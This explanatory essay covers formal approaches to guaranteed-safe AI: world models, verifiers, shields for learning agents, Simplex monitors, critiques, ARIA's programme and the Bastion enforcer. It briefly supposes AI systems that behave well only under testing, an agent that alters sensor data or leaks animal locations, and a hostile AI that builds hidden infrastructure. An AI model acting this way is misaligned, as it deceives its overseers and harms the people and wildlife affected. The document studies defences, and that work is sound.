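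The resulting rule limits the memory setting to at most 16. It looks like any other condition on an argument, but the engineer now has a proof that connects it to the website. If somebody moves the site to a machine with 8 gigabytes, the gate still enforces the limit of 16 and the proof is still valid, but an edit that sets the memory to 12 takes the site down.

Write wₜ for the state of the environment at step t, F for the set of acceptable states, and N(w, a) for the set of states that, according to the model, may follow action a in state w. The allowlist property was aₜ ∈ P(sₜ). The new property is

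wₜ ∈ F for every step t,

and a proof of it applies to the real system only if the real next state always lies in N(wₜ, aₜ).

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give this approach its name and a general definition. Their co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, that meets three criteria:

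- The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges as the verifier uses more computation.
- The world model covers all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and overestimates them where feasible.

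Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
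| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Fuzzing based on inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI, all audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
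| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | The same search, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

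Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The theorem about the coding agent's gate would score 5 for its world model, 3 for its specification and 9 for its verifier. Its world-model score is the maximum because the gate permits only listed actions whatever the environment does, so the theorem needs no world model. But the theorem would still hold if the website were down the whole time, so a high world-model score doesn't make up for a specification that omits the consequence the operator cares about.

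Writing that consequence into the specification can be hard. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. People disagree about what counts as "harmful" in edge cases, and whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who follows it. An engineer can instead prohibit something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a system that plans well may find actions that avoid it and still do harm.

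### A tank that must not overflow

The approach works well when the environment is simple. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a shield to systems that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The shield is a gate that uses a model to compute the permitted actions in each state. Bloem and others had earlier proposed shields for conventional systems.

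One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The model contains only a few facts:

- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second.
- Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed.
- After each change, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

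The tank must never overflow or run dry. Taking the level in whole litres, the acceptable levels are 1 to 99.

Suppose the level is 94 and the learner proposes opening the valve. A gate that only checks the next second would allow this, because the level can't exceed 96 in that time. The table shows the highest level possible under the model after that and compares it with opening at 93.

| Seconds after opening | Opened at 93 | Opened at 94 | Can the valve close? |
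|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 96 | No |
| 2 | 97 | 98 | No |
| 3 | 99 | 100 | Yes |

Opening the valve at a tank level of 94 breaks no rule for two seconds, but the tank may then overflow and nothing can prevent it. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening at any level above 93.

Software can find this limit by working backwards. It starts with all acceptable states and repeatedly removes every state from which no action is sure to lead to a remaining one. It removes a level of 98 with the valve locked open for one more second, because the level may reach 100. It then removes a level of 96 with the valve locked open for two more seconds, because that may lead to the state just removed. It keeps a level of 94 with the valve closed, because keeping the valve closed is still safe.

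The software repeats this until nothing changes. Call the remaining set W. The shield permits

P(w) = {a : N(w, a) ⊆ W},

the actions after which every possible next state is in W. The proof is another induction. The run starts in W, each permitted action leads to W, and every state in W is acceptable. At least one permitted action always exists, because the software would otherwise have removed the state. The shield is also as lenient as it can be: it refuses an action only if the model allows some course of events after which nobody could rule out a violation.

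With a ledger, the same calculation would refuse the first half of a money transfer whenever the balance couldn't also cover the second half.

With the tank, unlike most software, refusing an action isn't always safe. If the valve is closed and the level has fallen to 1, the tank may run dry within a second unless something opens the valve, so a gate that only refused bad proposals would fail. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore describe two kinds of shield. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

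### How much the model has to contain

The model of the tank leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because that doesn't affect safety. The learner discovers this relationship itself. The model also represents the flows as ranges instead of exact values. A safety model can therefore be much simpler than a full description of the system. Here, the software examined 602 states and built the shield in less than a second.

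Uncertainty about the environment makes the shield stricter. If the inflow could reach 5 litres a second, three seconds could add 15 litres, so the shield would block opening the valve above 84 litres. If the inflow could reach 33 litres a second, opening the valve would be unsafe at any level. But the tank would eventually run dry if the valve stayed closed, so W would be empty and no shield could exist.

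A range that is too narrow is worse, because nothing in the proof reveals it. If the real inflow reaches 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 can raise the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any run that departs from the model as a success for the system, so the theorem guarantees nothing after the departure.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on simulated robots, a simulated car, the tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Without a shield, the car was still crashing into walls at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, a shield that made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out left the learner's performance unchanged. The conditions were favourable, since the *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the learner received only images of the screen. Alshiekh and colleagues say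 the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that, with one function call, generates the model for a family of small grid worlds from the simulated environment. The software then computes the shield once, before training. In one of these worlds the floor is slippery and the agent may slide into lava whatever it does, so the software calculates the lowest achievable probability of that instead of trying to rule it out. In another, it computes the shield on the assumption that an adversary makes the worst possible moves. Generating the model automatically makes shielding much easier for researchers who already have a simulator, because the simulator's code contains all the rules of its world, but an engineer with a real tank still has to measure the flows.

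### Handing control to a simpler program

The Simplex architecture, which control engineers have used since the 1990s, avoids computing all of W. It combines a sophisticated, unverified controller with a simple, verified one and a monitor that switches between them.

For the tank, the simple controller could open the valve when the level is 20 or lower and close it when the level is 80 or higher. If the tank starts half full, this controller keeps the level between 20 and 81. It also never conflicts with the three-second rule, because the level takes at least 30 seconds to move from one threshold to the other.

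The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an overflow. Suppose the sophisticated controller proposes opening the valve when the level is 94. A second later, the level could be 96 with the valve locked open, and the simple controller couldn't prevent an overflow. The monitor therefore switches immediately, and the simple controller keeps the valve closed.

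Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller keeps the system safe. W contains every state from which some strategy could do so, so R ⊆ W. If the simple controller is poor, R may be much smaller than W, and the monitor will interrupt useful work that a shield would have allowed. But the engineer has to analyse only one simple program.

For many AI agents the fallback can be to stop, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous. In their example, a monitor compares what the car observes with what the main model predicts, and switches to a backup system if they disagree. The backup has a more limited specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the road, so it may still work when the main model is wrong.

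They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it stops or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A simple bound shows why this helps. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps in the model stays safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

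### The case for modelling the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for cases far harder than the tank with its one valve and two flows, including medical diagnosis, DNA synthesis and the climate. They argue that society already demands high standards for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that some AI systems will soon be at least as dangerous. Tests can't meet such a standard, because testers may miss a serious failure and a deceptive system may behave well only while people are testing it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that comes without quantitative safety bounds, as the law already bans drugs without them.

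The paper draws a historical comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that models save lives, but weaker evidence that proofs would, because bridge engineers use their models to estimate loads and then add safety margins.

Proponents expect AI to make the modelling practical. Language models could write the world model as a program that people can read. Bengio has developed another proposal, in which a neural network learns a probability distribution over many possible theories instead of selecting one. Other AI systems, trained only on mathematics and computer science so that they contain little information about the outside world, could then find the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect the effort to fall with use, because developers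 could check each new AI system against existing specifications.

The expectation about proofs looks sound, since language models have already written the proofs for PocketFlow and Tether. Modelling is a different problem, because it takes experiments, not software, to reject a false model of how a virus affects people.

### The case against

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but the proof didn't cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only around 20% of the risk.

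He adds that proofs about physical behaviour would be worth so much money that, if they were remotely practical, somebody would already be selling drones with a proof that they can't crash. The closest counterexample in the proponents' own literature comes from US military researchers, who put verified components, including seL4, on real vehicles such as a crewed helicopter. The components held up under sustained attack, but the example still supports him because the proofs covered the software and not how the helicopter flew.

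Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis, for which Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The effects of misinformation may be even harder to predict, because nobody can know in advance which people a chatbot's answer will reach. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles in time to help.

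The maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, makes a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks a world model only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't occur.

### The replies

One commenter on Dickson's post calls his DNA example a straw man, because the proposal was to check narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both the general check that Dickson attacks and, as an easier near-term goal, synthesisers that provably can't produce certain known pathogens. The easier goal is a rule about actions, because a gate inside the machine can compare each requested sequence with a list without any model of the human body. The gate would miss a dangerous sequence that nobody had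 listed, and catching one would require predicting its effects on the body.

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro accepts most of the specific criticisms but draws a different conclusion. He argues that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. He thinks the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. He also wrote that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

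Another commenter accepted that a program can carry proofs about its own behaviour, but asked how anyone would specify that it does no damage elsewhere. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To exclude this, the proof would need to cover every system the program might reach. Others disputed the appeal to physics. One wrote that, in practice, engineers use separate approximations for each problem and fill the gaps with measurements, so a proof can't simply build up from fundamental laws.

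When pressed, Omohundro described a narrower goal of protecting software, cryptography, hardware and social mechanisms against attacks by AI. This is much more plausible for the first three, because engineers design them and can change the design until a proof succeeds. When a commenter objected that a hostile AI could secretly build its own infrastructure, Omohundro called the problem potentially huge.

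Dalrymple and colleagues had also answered the objection that the world is too complex, in three ways:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is only as strong as the model is reliable. This is true, but as with the tank, a model that is uncertain enough permits nothing. They suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must consider. If that set includes everything a person might do after reading an email, no email is provably safe. To permit any, someone has to exclude some behaviours, and the exclusions may be wrong.
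- An AI can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI needs one plan that works, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful one. The AI's model may also be impossible for people to read.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them. This is their best reply. Even a gate relies on complete mediation. However, an assessor can check that assumption by examining the operator's own machines, which is far easier than checking a model of human biology.

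The disagreement therefore seems to depend mostly on the environment. A proof about consequences is realistic where engineers built the environment or can measure the few quantities that matter. The critics have the better case on the effects of advice, persuasion or new organisms, and nobody has yet produced a counterexample.

### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams were working on guarantees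 for safety-critical applications.

ARIA has since changed the programme's direction twice. It first dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team and moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected general AI models to acquire most of the needed capabilities anyway, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Teams from the first round are finishing their projects.

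In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann attributes the changes to AI advancing faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. By late 2026, ARIA was putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

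ARIA doesn't attribute the change to any failure of modelling, and it says it still believes in the vision. But with the new focus on cybersecurity, the programme will produce less evidence on the question that divides Dickson and Omohundro, because much of the environment there is itself code. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, including systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers certify together, much like Simplex.

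To model pharmaceutical supply chains, one project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. AI may speed up writing such a model, but somebody still has to find out how the supply chain works.

### Bastion, a verified layer between agent and world

In *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy propose an "operating system" for AI agents that would check both the agents' actions and the consequences. The paper's example is an agent that plans environmental projects. It might alter sensor data to hide the loss of a habitat, leak the locations of rare animals to poachers, or start a project that breaks an agreement on water rights.

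Bastion would have two parts, a shared library and a verified enforcer. Researchers, companies and governments would contribute policies, proofs and a world model to the library, written in F*, a programming language that can also express proofs. The agent would submit its commands as a short program, and the enforcer would check the program's types before running it, much as the compiler does in Odersky and colleagues' Scala system. Where types aren't enough, the enforcer would add checks while the program runs.

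A policy could combine fixed permissions with a model's judgement about the task. An access-control system such as Cedar supplies B, the set of folders that the agent may ever use. A second AI, trained to keep access to a minimum, names a set X of folders that the current task doesn't need. The agent gets

B \ X,

which means everything in B that isn't in X. The result is always a subset of B, so the second AI can't add a folder, whatever it outputs. If it makes a mistake, it may leave the agent with too much of B or with too little to finish the task. Progent needed a solver to detect updates that expanded a policy, but here the form of the rule makes expansion impossible.

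This would keep the agent from writing to the sensor folder, and rules about information flow could deal with the leak to poachers. For the water agreement, the agent would have to submit a proof that its project is very likely to have the intended effect and avoid the unwanted ones. The enforcer could check the proof, but the proof's value would depend on a model of the river and the people who use it. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this part needs a robust world model. They presented Bastion in 2024 as a recently started project and listed the enforcer's main safety properties as theorems still to prove.
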